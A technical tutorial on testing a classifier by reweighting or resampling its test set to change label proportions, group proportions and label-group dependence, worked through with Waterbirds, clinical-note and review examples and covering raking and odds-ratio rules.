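# Testing a classifier by changing the proportions of labels and groups in its test set

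## What the test does and what it assumes

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a text, to one of a set of classes. Researchers usually summarise how well it works by its accuracy, the share of examples in a test set that it classifies correctly. Accuracy depends on the test set as well as the classifier. If a classifier handles some kinds of example better than others, its accuracy will be higher on a test set that contains more of the kinds it handles well, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed.

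To test a classifier under changed proportions, an evaluator runs it once on a labelled test set, records which examples it got right, and calculates what its accuracy would be if those examples were mixed in different proportions. This requires no new data or retraining. Evaluators usually do this because they suspect the classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A simpler reason is that some classes are more common in some places than in others. For example, a disease may be rare in one clinic and common in another.

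### Labels, groups and cells

The image benchmark Waterbirds is an example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The **label**, written Y, is the class the classifier has to predict, which in Waterbirds is waterbird or landbird. The **group**, written G, is the value of a second recorded attribute, which in Waterbirds is a water or land background. A **cell** is one combination of a label and a group, such as waterbirds on land. Many papers use "group" for what is called a cell here, so the "worst-group accuracy" in their tables is the lowest accuracy in any cell.

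The test set has 5,794 images. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) lists 2,255 landbirds on land, 2,255 landbirds on water, 642 waterbirds on land and 642 waterbirds on water. Dividing each of these four cell counts by the total gives the **joint table**, the proportions of all four cells. A **marginal** is the proportion of a label or a group, ignoring the other attribute. In this test set, the marginals are 22.2% for waterbirds and 50% for water backgrounds.

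**Dependence** is how far the joint table departs from one in which label and group are independent. A convenient measure is the covariance c, the share of waterbirds on water minus the product of the two marginals:

c = P(waterbird, water) − P(waterbird) × P(water)

The covariance c is zero in the test set, because each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. It is 0.160 in the training set, whose 4,795 images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

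Sagawa and colleagues created this gap on purpose. In training, they put 95% of each kind of bird on its matching background to encourage the classifier to use the background as a shortcut. In the test set, they split each kind evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare cells would have enough images to measure accuracy. With the training proportions, a test set of the same size would contain only about 68 waterbirds on land. They could choose the split because they made the images themselves, whereas researchers using ordinary photographs can't produce more images for a rare cell on demand.

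### One accuracy figure, one mixture

Write a(y,g) for the **cell accuracy**, the share of examples in a cell that the classifier gets right, and q(y,g) for the proportion of that cell in some mixture. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

accuracy = Σ q(y,g) × a(y,g), summed over all cells

Changing the proportions q changes the average, even though every a stays the same. The evaluator weights each test image by its cell's target proportion divided by that cell's actual proportion in the test set. To match the training mixture, for example, the evaluator counts each landbird on land 1.87 times and each waterbird on land about 0.11 times. Resampling instead reaches the target proportions by keeping or dropping whole images.

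The published figures for Waterbirds already involve such a reweighting. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues reported an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a lowest cell accuracy of 60.0% for a ResNet-50, a common image network, with standard training. They computed the average by weighting the four cells by their training proportions. At the test set's own proportions, the same classifier could have scored at most 95.6%, because it had a 40% error rate in one cell and every cell holds at least 11.1% of the test images. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues listed 98.1% on average and 76.8% in the worst cell for a ResNet-50 with standard training. The two averages differ by less than a point, but the worst-cell accuracies differ by nearly 17 points, so average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in the rare cells.

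### Three ways to change the mixture

A table of four proportions that sum to one has three free quantities. With two labels and two groups, these can be the label marginal p (the share of waterbirds), the group marginal r (the share of water backgrounds) and the covariance c:

- waterbirds on water: pr + c
- waterbirds on land: p(1 − r) − c
- landbirds on water: (1 − p)r − c
- landbirds on land: (1 − p)(1 − r) + c

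An evaluator can change the proportions of labels, the proportions of groups, or the dependence between label and group while keeping both sets of proportions fixed. Any other change to a two-by-two table of labels and groups combines two or more of these.

A made-up classifier correctly labels 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 65% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Its overall accuracy under six mixtures of these groups is as follows.

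| Mixture | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set as released | 38.9% | 38.9% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 87.4% |
| Label marginal: waterbirds raised to 50% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 84.8% |
| Group marginal: water backgrounds raised to 80% | 15.6% | 62.3% | 4.4% | 17.7% | 85.0% |
| Dependence: c raised to 0.10 | 48.9% | 28.9% | 1.1% | 21.1% | 92.3% |
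| Dependence: c lowered to −0.10 | 28.9% | 48.9% | 21.1% | 1.1% | 82.5% |
| Training proportions | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% | 97.0% |

Adding waterbirds lowers accuracy because this classifier is worse on waterbirds overall. Adding water backgrounds lowers it by nearly the same amount because most birds in the set are landbirds, and the classifier often misclassifies landbirds over water. The two rows that change the dependence between label and background have the same marginals, 22.2% waterbirds and 50% water backgrounds, but their accuracies differ by almost ten points, so checking only how common each label and each background is would miss the difference.

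The training proportions also show why it is useful to change one quantity at a time. Switching from the released test set to the training mixture raises accuracy by 9.6 points, but it changes all three quantities. The share of water backgrounds falls from 50% to 26%, the covariance rises from 0 to 0.160, and the share of waterbirds rises by one point. The two accuracies alone are not enough to determine how much of the gain in accuracy comes from the background shortcut.

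### The fixed-cell assumption

This arithmetic treats the cell accuracies as constants, which they are if the inputs within each cell keep the same distribution while the cell proportions change. This condition is the **fixed-cell assumption**, written as p(x|y,g) fixed, where x is the input. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) makes the same assumption and lets the joint distribution of label and group change through the correlation between them or through one of the marginals. It describes a hidden common cause that could produce such changes, such as which hospital the patients attend.

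The fixed-cell assumption is the better-known label shift assumption applied to the pair (label, group) instead of to the label alone. Under ordinary label shift, the label proportions p(y) change while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each label, stays the same. Covariate shift, a related and also better-known assumption, is that the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same.

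Waterbirds shows why the assumption must condition on both the label and the background. In the training set 95% of waterbirds are on water, compared with 50% in the test set, so the typical waterbird photograph differs between the two and the ordinary label shift assumption fails. The covariate shift assumption fails too, because 85% of training images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with 22% of such test images. If a bird pictured over a lake is too blurred to identify, the correct probability that it is a waterbird therefore depends on which set the picture came from. Within each of the four combinations of bird type and background, however, the same cutting and pasting produced the training and test images.

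The test assumes that the images within each cell stay the same when the proportions of the cells change. Reweighting a test set makes this true by construction, because every mixture draws on the same images. The assumption could be wrong when someone uses the result to forecast how the classifier will perform on other data. The forecast then depends on waterbirds on land at the new site resembling the 642 in the test set. A gull in a car park counts as a waterbird on land but may not resemble them.

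The method also requires a recorded label and group for every test example, and some examples in every cell that the target mixture includes, because an empty cell has no accuracy to reweight. The classifier must also classify each input independently of the others. The method that Sun and colleagues propose does not do this, because it estimates the new joint table from a batch of unlabelled inputs and adjusts its predictions accordingly. Its cell accuracies can therefore change with the mixture, and an evaluator would have to rerun it on every resampled test set.

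### Where the practice came from

Varying the label marginal alone comes from quantification, the task of estimating how many members of a set belong to a class rather than classifying each one correctly. In *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, Forman (2005) gave the example of counting the news articles about terrorism each month. Such a count is only interesting if it can change, but standard cross-validation keeps the class proportions the same in training and testing. For 21 text classification tasks, Forman randomly removed positive or negative examples from the data left over after training to make test sets that were 5% positive, 10% positive, and so on up to 95%. He excluded what he called class drift, in which the character of a class changes over time. Excluding it is the same as making the fixed-cell assumption for a table with labels and no groups.

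The procedure became standard in that field under the name "artificial prevalence protocol". González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, trace it to Forman and describe it as central to most empirical evaluations of quantification methods. They also report the criticism that it generates class proportions that would not occur in practice. Some researchers have instead split timestamped data into periods and used the proportions that occur naturally in each, but suitable datasets are scarce and the shifts in them are sometimes small. In this literature, label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "class-prior change", among other names.

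Work on text classifiers introduced the second attribute. In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether a Twitter user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the second attribute, and whether a film review was positive, with the second attribute being whether the film was a horror film. They varied the share of positive labels within one group from 10% to 90% by choosing which examples to include, without altering any labels. To isolate the effect of the changing relationship between label and group, they kept the overall proportions of each the same in the training and test data. Accuracy could fall steeply as the difference between the training and test relationships grew.

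Their follow-up work kept the design. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) dealt with training data in which the second attribute is not recorded and a separate classifier has to predict it. In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) named the change "confounding shift" and illustrated the sampling with 100 users spread evenly over the four combinations of gender and city. Leaving some users out produces a set in which 90% of the men live in New York, although half the users are still men and half still live in New York. The covariance rises from 0 to 0.20, and the marginals are unchanged.

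These experiments resampled the training data as well, and so compared many trained classifiers. Testing one finished classifier is a smaller job, in which only the test set changes:

1. Decide which proportion moves and which ones stay fixed.
2. Build the shifted test sets by reweighting or resampling.
3. Plot the accuracy curve, meaning accuracy against the proportion or the dependence that moves, and read its slope and shape.
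4. Choose the score and put error bars on it.
5. Compare the curve with published results and with benchmark figures, after checking which mixture each of them refers to.
6. Judge whether the fixed-cell assumption is credible for the data the classifier will meet.

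## Deciding which proportions move and which stay fixed

Suppose an evaluator wants a test set in which half the birds are waterbirds and half the backgrounds are water. Many test sets fit that description. In one, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. In another, the backgrounds are swapped. The made-up classifier in the table above would score 97.0% on the first and 72.5% on the second, although the two sets have identical marginals. The evaluator therefore also has to decide how labels and backgrounds are paired, even when the aim is only to change how common the labels are.

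### How much room the marginals leave

Write q11 for the share of images that are waterbirds on water. Given the label marginal p and the group marginal r, the other three cells follow by subtraction:

- waterbirds on land: p − q11
- landbirds on water: r − q11
- landbirds on land: 1 − p − r + q11

None of the four can be negative, so q11 has to lie between two bounds:

max(0, p + r − 1) ≤ q11 ≤ min(p, r)

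At the upper bound at least one mismatching cell is empty, and at the lower bound at least one matching cell is.

Because q11 equals pr + c, the bounds also limit the covariance c. With the marginals of the Waterbirds test set, 22.2% waterbirds and 50% water backgrounds, c must lie between −0.111 and 0.111. The covariance in the training set is 0.160, so an evaluator who wants to reproduce it in the test set has to change at least one of the test set's marginals.

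### Three rules for the dependence

A collection of 1,000 photographs has 350 waterbirds on water, 150 waterbirds on land, 150 landbirds on water and 350 landbirds on land. Waterbirds and water backgrounds each make up 50% of the collection, and c is 0.10. The evaluator lowers the share of waterbirds to 20% and keeps water backgrounds at 50%. The table shows how much the result depends on which of three rules the evaluator uses.

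| Rule | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water | Waterbirds that are on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 350 | 150 | 150 | 350 | 70% |
| Independence | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Constant covariance | 500 | 300 | 0 | 200 | 100% |
| Constant odds ratio | 460 | 340 | 40 | 160 | 80% |

The made-up classifier would score 87.6%, 92.5% and 90.5% on the three new sets.

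Under independence, q11 equals pr, and p can take any value from 0% to 100%. This rule suits an evaluator who wants to know how accuracy depends on label frequency when the background carries no information about the label. Sun and colleagues use the independent table as their balanced reference, and cite Makar and colleagues' result that a classifier trained on it will not learn a shortcut between the two attributes. The drawback is that the original collection is not on the curve. At 50% waterbirds, the independent table has 250 images in every cell, so moving to it from the original collection already changes the dependence between label and background. A fair comparison therefore starts from the classifier's 84.8% accuracy on that table, not its 89.7% on the original collection.

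Constant covariance sets q11 to pr + c with c unchanged. Every cell then changes linearly with p, which makes the arithmetic easy. For a positive c, however, p has to stay between c/(1 − r) and 1 − c/r, which here means between 20% and 80%. The table shows the lower end, where no waterbirds on land remain. How strong an association c represents also depends on p. At 50% waterbirds, 0.10 is two-fifths of the largest covariance the marginals allow, while at 20% it is the largest. The rule can be used to calculate how much accuracy changes with p when c stays the same, but it is hard to think of a process in the world that would keep c constant.

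The odds ratio, written ψ, compares the odds that a waterbird is on water with the odds that a landbird is:

ψ = (waterbirds on water × landbirds on land) / (waterbirds on land × landbirds on water)

In the original collection it is 350 × 350 / (150 × 150), or 5.44. For given marginals and any ψ other than 1, the matching cell is

q11 = [B − √(B² − 4ψ(ψ − 1)pr)] / [2(ψ − 1)], where B = 1 + (ψ − 1)(p + r)

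Raking, which rescales a table's rows and columns until both marginals match their targets, produces the same table. Each rescaling multiplies one row or column by a single factor. That factor appears once in the numerator of ψ and once in the denominator, so it cancels and ψ stays the same. Only one table with the target marginals has this ψ, because ψ rises steadily from zero to infinity as q11 moves from its lower bound to its upper bound.

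This rule allows any p strictly between 0% and 100%, as long as the starting table has no empty cell. Rescaling can't fill an empty cell. If a collection had no waterbirds on land, for example, its waterbirds could never outnumber its water backgrounds.

Keeping the odds ratio constant can also be interpreted as a uniform change, because the label's odds change by the same factor in every group. In the example, the odds that a picture shows a waterbird fall to about a fifth of what they were on both backgrounds, from 2.33 to 0.47 on water and from 0.43 to 0.09 on land. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) builds shifts in this way, by adding a number to the logarithm of an event's odds. The change is uniform when that number is the same for everyone. An evaluator who expects a label to become rarer for reasons unrelated to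 the groups, and the mix of groups to stay the same, should probably start with this rule.

The three rules give the same result on the Waterbirds test set as released. Its covariance is 0 and its odds ratio is 1, so keeping either constant keeps label and group independent. The choice of rule matters when label and group are dependent in the test set, as they usually are in data that nobody has balanced.

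### Why class weights are a different test

The usual way to change how common a label is in Waterbirds is to give every waterbird one weight and every landbird another. This also changes how common each background is, because bird type and background are correlated. In the training set, the largest combination of bird type and background has 3,498 images and the smallest has 56 (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Change is Hard*).

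In this set, 23.2% of the images are waterbirds and 25.9% have a water background. If class weights raise waterbirds to 50%, water backgrounds also rise to 50%. This happens because 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes, and class weights don't change either percentage. If p is the share of waterbirds, the share of water backgrounds is 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p), so raising waterbirds by ten percentage points raises water backgrounds by nine.

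The next table compares this with two ways of reaching 50% waterbirds while keeping water backgrounds at 25.9%.

| Mixture | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training counts | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% | 0.160 |
| Class weights | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 0.225 |
| Backgrounds fixed, constant odds ratio | 49.9% | 0.1% | 24.3% | 25.7% | 0.128 |
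| Backgrounds fixed, independence | 37.1% | 12.9% | 37.1% | 12.9% | 0 |

The table has no row for constant covariance because keeping the covariance constant with 50% waterbirds would require landbirds on water to make up −3.1% of the images. With these training counts, the covariance can stay constant only when waterbirds make up between 21.6% and 38.0% of the images.

All three new mixtures are half waterbirds, but waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the first, 24.3% of the second and 37.1% of the third. A classifier that relies on the background would do best by far on the first mixture. The made-up classifier would score 95.8% on it, compared with 89.7% and 83.4% on the others. Class weights raise the share of waterbirds but keep them mostly on their usual background. An evaluator who used these weights and saw accuracy barely move from its 97.0% at the training proportions might wrongly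 conclude that the classifier copes well with more waterbirds.

Class weights preserve the odds ratio, which is about 359 in this set, because they multiply whole rows. They differ from raking only in that they don't fix the group marginal. They are the right choice for ordinary label shift, where a label becomes more common but each label keeps its own mix of groups.

The same thing happens in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair colour and the group is sex. Sagawa and colleagues count only 1,387 blond men among its 162,770 training images, and Sun and colleagues found no significant shift in the cell proportions between its training and test data. Giving the blond portraits in that test set more weight would therefore reduce the share of men.

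### Changing only the dependence

To find out whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, the evaluator can keep the overall proportions of labels and groups fixed and change only the association between label and group.

Landeiro and Culotta (2017) use b = P(y=1|z=1), the share of positive labels in one of the two groups, where z is the group. In Waterbirds, b would be the share of water-background pictures that show a waterbird. Once p and r are fixed, b determines the whole table. The cell for waterbirds on water backgrounds, q11, is br, and the share of waterbirds among land backgrounds is (p − br)/(1 − r). Label and group are independent when b equals p.

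Landeiro and Culotta gave the training and test sets different values of b and reported the gap between the two correlations. They had balanced both their datasets on label and group, so the correlation is 2b − 1. With unequal marginals, the maximum correlation is lower. The correlation is 0.87 in the Waterbirds training set, but it can't exceed 0.53 with the test set's marginals.

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a ratio instead. The classifier detected drug abuse recorded in clinical notes, which were grouped by source, either the University of Washington Medical Center or MIMIC, a collection of intensive care records. The ratio, α, is the share of MIMIC notes that are positive divided by the share of Washington notes that are positive. Label and group are independent when α is 1. In the training sets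 α was fixed at 0.4, with 20% of MIMIC notes and 50% of Washington notes positive. In the test sets α ran from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.05, while the overall proportion of positive notes and the proportion of notes from each source stayed the same as in training.

Ding and colleagues could not use some of their combinations, for two reasons. Some values of α are impossible however many notes there are. If 10% of the notes come from MIMIC, the training rates make 47% of all notes positive, and every MIMIC note in the test set is positive when α reaches about 2.4, so α can't go higher. Other combinations required more notes than they had. They drew 2,000 training notes and 500 test notes without repeats, so a mixture with 80% MIMIC notes would have required 2,000 MIMIC notes, and they had only 1,877. Dropping the impossible combinations left 1,287 settings.

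Equal steps in α are not equal steps in dependence. All negative dependence falls between 0 and 1, and an α of 2 represents the same strength of dependence as 0.5, in the opposite direction. The ratio also depends on which label counts as positive. If 40% of notes in one group and 20% in the other are positive, the ratio is 2 for positive notes but 0.75 for negative ones, whereas swapping the labels simply changes the odds ratio to its reciprocal.

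Sun and colleagues mix two tables, which they call anchors. Label and group are perfectly correlated in one and perfectly anticorrelated in the other. The proportion λ of the second anchor runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 21 tables. Their text uses λ for the proportion of one anchor and the caption of their anchor table uses it for the other, so anyone reusing the scheme should check which anchor λ refers to.

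Mixing two anchor distributions keeps the marginals fixed only if both anchors have the same marginals. A perfect positive correlation between label and group requires their proportions to be equal (p = r), and a perfect negative one requires them to sum to 1 (p = 1 − r), so the two anchors can share marginals only when both proportions are 50%. Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease, and that all the sick patients are men and all the healthy ones women in the first anchor, with the sexes reversed in the second. As λ, the weight on the second anchor, goes from 0 to 1, the share of men rises from 20% to 80%, so a curve plotted against λ combines the effect of the changing dependence between disease and sex with the effect of the changing share of men.

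When both marginals are 50%, the measures convert into one another as follows. The λ column puts the positively correlated anchor at 0.

| Covariance c | b | α | λ | Correlation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | −0.8 | 0.01 |
| −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.70 | −0.4 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 5.44 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 81 |

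Changing a single parameter can change more than one quantity. Sun and colleagues describe a method by Makino and colleagues that raises every cell proportion to the same power. Taking the square root of each proportion in the Waterbirds training set, then rescaling the results to sum to one, lowers the odds ratio from 359 to 19. It also raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 35% and the share of water backgrounds from 26% to 41%.

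### Matching the test to the change expected in use

An evaluator who wants to forecast a classifier's accuracy in a new setting should choose which proportions to hold fixed based on what is likely to change there. Two kinds of change can have similar effects on the overall proportions of labels and groups but need different tests.

In the first kind of shift, the mix of groups changes but each group keeps its own rate of positive labels, so P(Y|G) is fixed. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, call this **demographic shift**. In the clinical notes of Ding and colleagues, for example, drug abuse appears in 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes, and MIMIC supplies 43% of the total. If MIMIC's share rose to 80% and neither rate changed, the overall share of positive notes would fall from 32% to 24%. If an evaluator changed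 the mix of groups this way but held the overall share at 32%, the rate within at least one source would have to rise, so the test would no longer be one of demographic shift.

In the second kind of shift, the rate of positive labels changes within the groups. Asiaee and Aryan call this **group-conditional prior probability shift**. In their example, a hospital's model dates from 2019, and by 2023 the disease has become much more common in one demographic group but stayed stable in another. The fixed-cell assumption still holds, since sick and healthy patients within each group look the same as before. The two kinds of shift can also happen together.

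Suppose the hospital's two groups are equal in size and 10% of each had the disease in 2019. If the rate rises to 30% in one group, the overall rate doubles to 20% and the covariance between disease and group rises from 0 to 0.05. Reproducing this shift requires changing both the label marginal and the dependence between label and group. If both marginals stayed fixed, the rate in that group could rise only to 20%, at which point nobody in the other group would have the disease.

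The table below lists what to hold fixed for each kind of change, assuming that label and group are dependent to begin with.

| Expected change | Stays fixed | Usually moves |
|---|---|---|
| A label becomes more common and keeps its mix of groups | P(G given Y), odds ratio | both marginals, covariance |
| The mix of groups changes and each group keeps its label rate | P(Y given G), odds ratio | both marginals, covariance |
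| The odds of the label change by the same factor in every group | group marginal, odds ratio | label marginal, covariance |
| The label rate changes by different amounts in different groups | group marginal | label marginal, covariance, odds ratio |
| The attribute becomes more or less common within each label | label marginal | group marginal, covariance, often odds ratio |

The last row covers changes in practices rather than in the population. In the running example of Thams and colleagues, the label is whether a patient has a disease, and one recorded attribute is whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. The order helps to predict the disease, so a model may rely on it. If doctors start ordering more tests, the number of sick patients stays the same and the number of tested patients goes up. Holding both marginals fixed would require every additional test for a sick patient to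 be matched by one fewer test for a healthy patient.

The proportions of other attributes can change without the evaluator noticing. Thams and colleagues point out that age also influences who gets tested. If an evaluator changes the testing rate for sick and healthy patients but ignores age, the reweighted test set will have a different age distribution from the original. A real change in testing policy would not make the patients older or younger. The evaluator can fix this by including age when calculating the weights, which means dividing the data into more cells.

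Holding a marginal fixed can also produce an implausible test set. In the Waterbirds training data, raising waterbirds to 50% while keeping water backgrounds at 26% puts at least 48% of the waterbirds on land, whichever rule the evaluator picks, compared with 5% originally. Few collections of ordinary bird photographs would have so many waterbirds on land. The result still shows how much the classifier relies on the background, but it would poorly predict performance at a site with more waterbirds, where more of the pictures would presumably show water too.

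Fixing nothing leads to the opposite problem. Sagawa and colleagues search all mixtures of the cells for the one with the highest expected loss. Since that loss is a weighted average of the cells' losses, the worst mixture always consists entirely of the worst cell. For the made-up classifier, every picture in that mixture shows a waterbird on land.

There should also be a reason for the value at which a marginal is held. Ding and colleagues think the gap between their two sources probably reflects how the notes were sampled rather than how common drug abuse was at each site. The corpus builders had selected 71% of the training notes to include more of the rare risk factors. Holding the share of positive notes at its value in such a dataset would preserve a choice the annotators made. If someone has measured the proportion in the population where the classifier will be used, that is the figure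 to hold fixed.

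## Building the shifted test sets

After choosing a target table, the evaluator has to make an existing test set match it, usually by giving each example a weight. Drawing a new set of whole examples is noisier, but some methods require it.

### Weighting the examples

The procedure has five steps:

1. Count the examples in each cell and divide by the total, n. This gives each cell's observed share, s(y,g).
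2. Write down each cell's target share, q(y,g). The targets must sum to one, and a cell with no examples must have a target of zero.
3. Give every example in a cell the weight w(y,g) = q(y,g) / s(y,g).
4. Run the classifier and record which examples it gets right.
5. Add up the weights of the correct examples and divide by the sum of all the weights.

Only the target changes from one point on the accuracy curve to the next, so the evaluator repeats steps 2, 3 and 5 and reuses the same predictions.

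Survey statisticians call this post-stratification and use it to make a sample of respondents match a population. In *balance*, a paper on a Meta software package for weighting surveys, Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) also multiply each weight by a constant so that the weights sum to the population size. This constant cancels in step 5, so it doesn't matter here.

The result equals the target-weighted sum of the cell accuracies. A cell contains n × s(y,g) examples, and the classifier gets a share a(y,g) of them right. The total weight of those correct examples is

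n × s(y,g) × a(y,g) × q(y,g) / s(y,g) = n × q(y,g) × a(y,g)

The example weights sum to n because the targets sum to one. Adding up the cells and dividing by n gives Σ q(y,g) × a(y,g).

For example, an evaluator has 2,000 photographs in the same proportions as the collection above, with 70% of waterbirds on water and 70% of landbirds on land. The evaluator wants a test set with 20% waterbirds, 50% water backgrounds and the same odds ratio. The classifier is the made-up one from before.

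| Cell | Images | Correct | Observed share | Target share | Weight | Weighted correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | 700 | 693 | 35% | 46% | 1.314 | 910.8 |
| Landbird, water | 300 | 240 | 15% | 34% | 2.267 | 544.0 |
| Waterbird, land | 300 | 195 | 15% | 4% | 0.267 | 52.0 |
| Waterbird, water | 700 | 665 | 35% | 16% | 0.457 | 304.0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,793 | 100% | 100% | | 1,810.8 |

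The weighted accuracy is 1,810.8 / 2,000, or 90.5%, compared with 89.7% before weighting. Setting the target equal to the observed table is a quick check on the code, because every weight should then be 1 and the result should equal the ordinary accuracy.

### Drawing whole examples

Subsampling without replacement reaches the target proportions by leaving examples out. The maximum size of the resulting set is the smallest value of n(y,g) / q(y,g) across the cells, where n(y,g) is the number of examples in a cell and q(y,g) is the cell's target proportion. In the example, landbirds on water have the smallest value, 300 / 0.34, which limits the set to 882 images. The evaluator keeps all 300 landbirds on water, 406 landbirds on land, 141 waterbirds on water and 35 waterbirds on land, and discards the other 1,118 photographs.

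The result also depends on which images are kept by chance. Accuracy would vary around 90.5% across repeated subsamples, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, even though the classifier and the target stay the same. Averaging many subsamples removes most of this variation and gives a result close to the weighted accuracy, which the evaluator could have calculated directly. González and colleagues drew 50 test samples of 500 product reviews at each setting.

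Sampling with replacement can produce a set of any size, but it repeats examples. To get 2,000 images in the target proportions, the evaluator would draw 680 times from the 300 landbirds on water. About 31 of those birds would never be drawn, and many others would appear three times or more. The scatter would be about 0.6 points, more than with the subsample of 882 distinct images, because that subsample includes every landbird on water exactly once. Duplicates also make a test set look more informative than it is. In *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification*, Bunse, Moreo and colleagues (2023) avoid duplicates within a sample by drawing it without replacement, then returning all its items to the pool before drawing the next. Different samples can therefore share items.

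For a classifier that treats each input separately, weighting is therefore the better choice. Whole examples are necessary when a method adapts to the test set as a batch, as the method of Sun and colleagues does. A widely used method of this kind is SLD, which takes its name from its inventors, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker. It starts from a classifier that outputs a probability for each label and repeats two steps:

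- It averages the probabilities over the batch to estimate how common each label is.
- It multiplies each original probability by the label's estimated share divided by its training share, then rescales each example's probabilities to sum to one.

It stops when the estimates converge. The same photograph can then receive different labels depending on how many waterbirds are in its batch.

Even then, the classifier needs to run only once. *QuaPy* (Moreo, Esuli and Sebastiani, 2021) describes software that stores the classifier's outputs for the whole pool and reuses them in every sample. With SLD, only the two repeated steps have to run again. It is also sensible to keep the batch size the same along the curve, because a method estimates label shares less precisely from 200 examples than from 2,000. The target with the lowest maximum subsample size then sets the size for all of them.

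The sampling code should draw from each cell separately. González and colleagues did this for reviews of books and electronics, labeled positive or negative. To change the share of books, they drew the required number of reviews from each category and gave both categories the same proportion of positives. This kept label and group independent in every sample, as the independence rule requires.

### Raking a larger table

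The formula for q11 in the previous section works only for two labels and two groups. With more labels or groups, an evaluator can use raking to set new marginals while keeping the original pattern of dependence.

Suppose a collection of 1,000 reviews has three labels, with 30% negative, 20% neutral and 50% positive, and two groups, with 60% books and 40% electronics. The evaluator wants a test set that is 50% negative, 20% neutral and 30% positive, still with 60% books.

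The first step multiplies each label's row by its target total divided by its current total. Counts of negative reviews are multiplied by 500/300 and counts of positive reviews by 300/500. The label totals now match their targets, but only 506.7 of the 1,000 reviews are of books, instead of 600. The second step therefore multiplies all the book cells by 600/506.7 and all the electronics cells by 400/493.3. This corrects the group totals but moves the label totals off their targets again, though by less than before, so the procedure repeats the first step.

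| Stage | Negative, books | Negative, electronics | Neutral, books | Neutral, electronics | Positive, books | Positive, electronics | Largest error in a marginal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| Labels scaled | 166.7 | 333.3 | 100 | 100 | 240 | 60 | 93.3 |
| Groups scaled | 197.4 | 270.3 | 118.4 | 81.1 | 284.2 | 48.6 | 32.9 |
| Labels scaled | 211.0 | 289.0 | 118.7 | 81.3 | 256.2 | 43.8 | 14.1 |
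| Groups scaled | 216.1 | 279.1 | 121.6 | 78.5 | 262.3 | 42.4 | 4.8 |
| Limit | 219.4 | 280.6 | 122.0 | 78.0 | 258.6 | 41.4 | 0 |

Dividing the last row by the first gives the weights. A negative book review counts 2.19 times and a positive electronics review 0.41 times.

Sarig and colleagues list three stopping rules: a maximum number of rounds, a maximum error in the marginals, and a minimum change from one round to the next. They also warn that the order of the variables can affect the result. The order makes no difference once a two-way table has converged, but if the adjustment stops early, the table matches only the marginal that was adjusted last.

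Raking preserves the odds ratio for every pair of labels, as it does in a two-by-two table. The odds that a review is of a book are eight times as high for positive reviews as for negative ones, both before raking and in the limit.

Each weight is the product of one factor for the label and one for the group. This explains why raking gives the table closest to the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a table t is from a table s:

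KL(t‖s) = Σ t(y,g) × log[t(y,g) / s(y,g)]

It is zero when the two tables are identical and positive otherwise. Let s be the original table, q the raked one, and t any other table with the target marginals. Since q is s times a label factor and a group factor, log(q/s) is a label term plus a group term. The average of such a sum depends only on the marginals, and t and q have the same marginals, so averaging log(q/s) over t gives the same number as averaging it over q, which is KL(q‖s). Splitting log(t/s) into log(t/q) + log(q/s) and averaging over t then gives

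KL(t‖s) = KL(t‖q) + KL(q‖s)

The first term on the right is positive unless t is the raked table, so every other table is farther from the original. In the example, the raked table has a divergence of 0.12 from the original, using natural logarithms. The table with the same marginals but with labels and groups independent has a divergence of 0.21.

According to Albertus and Berthet (2018), in *Auxiliary information*, Deming and Stephan introduced the algorithm with the mistaken claim that it minimised a chi-square distance. Stephan noticed the mistake two years later, and Ireland and Kullback eventually proved rigorously that the algorithm minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With two marginals to match at once, the order of the tables in the divergence matters, and only the order used here, with the new table first, leads to the raked table. Albertus and Berthet put the old table first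 when they describe a single rescaling, where either order gives the same answer.

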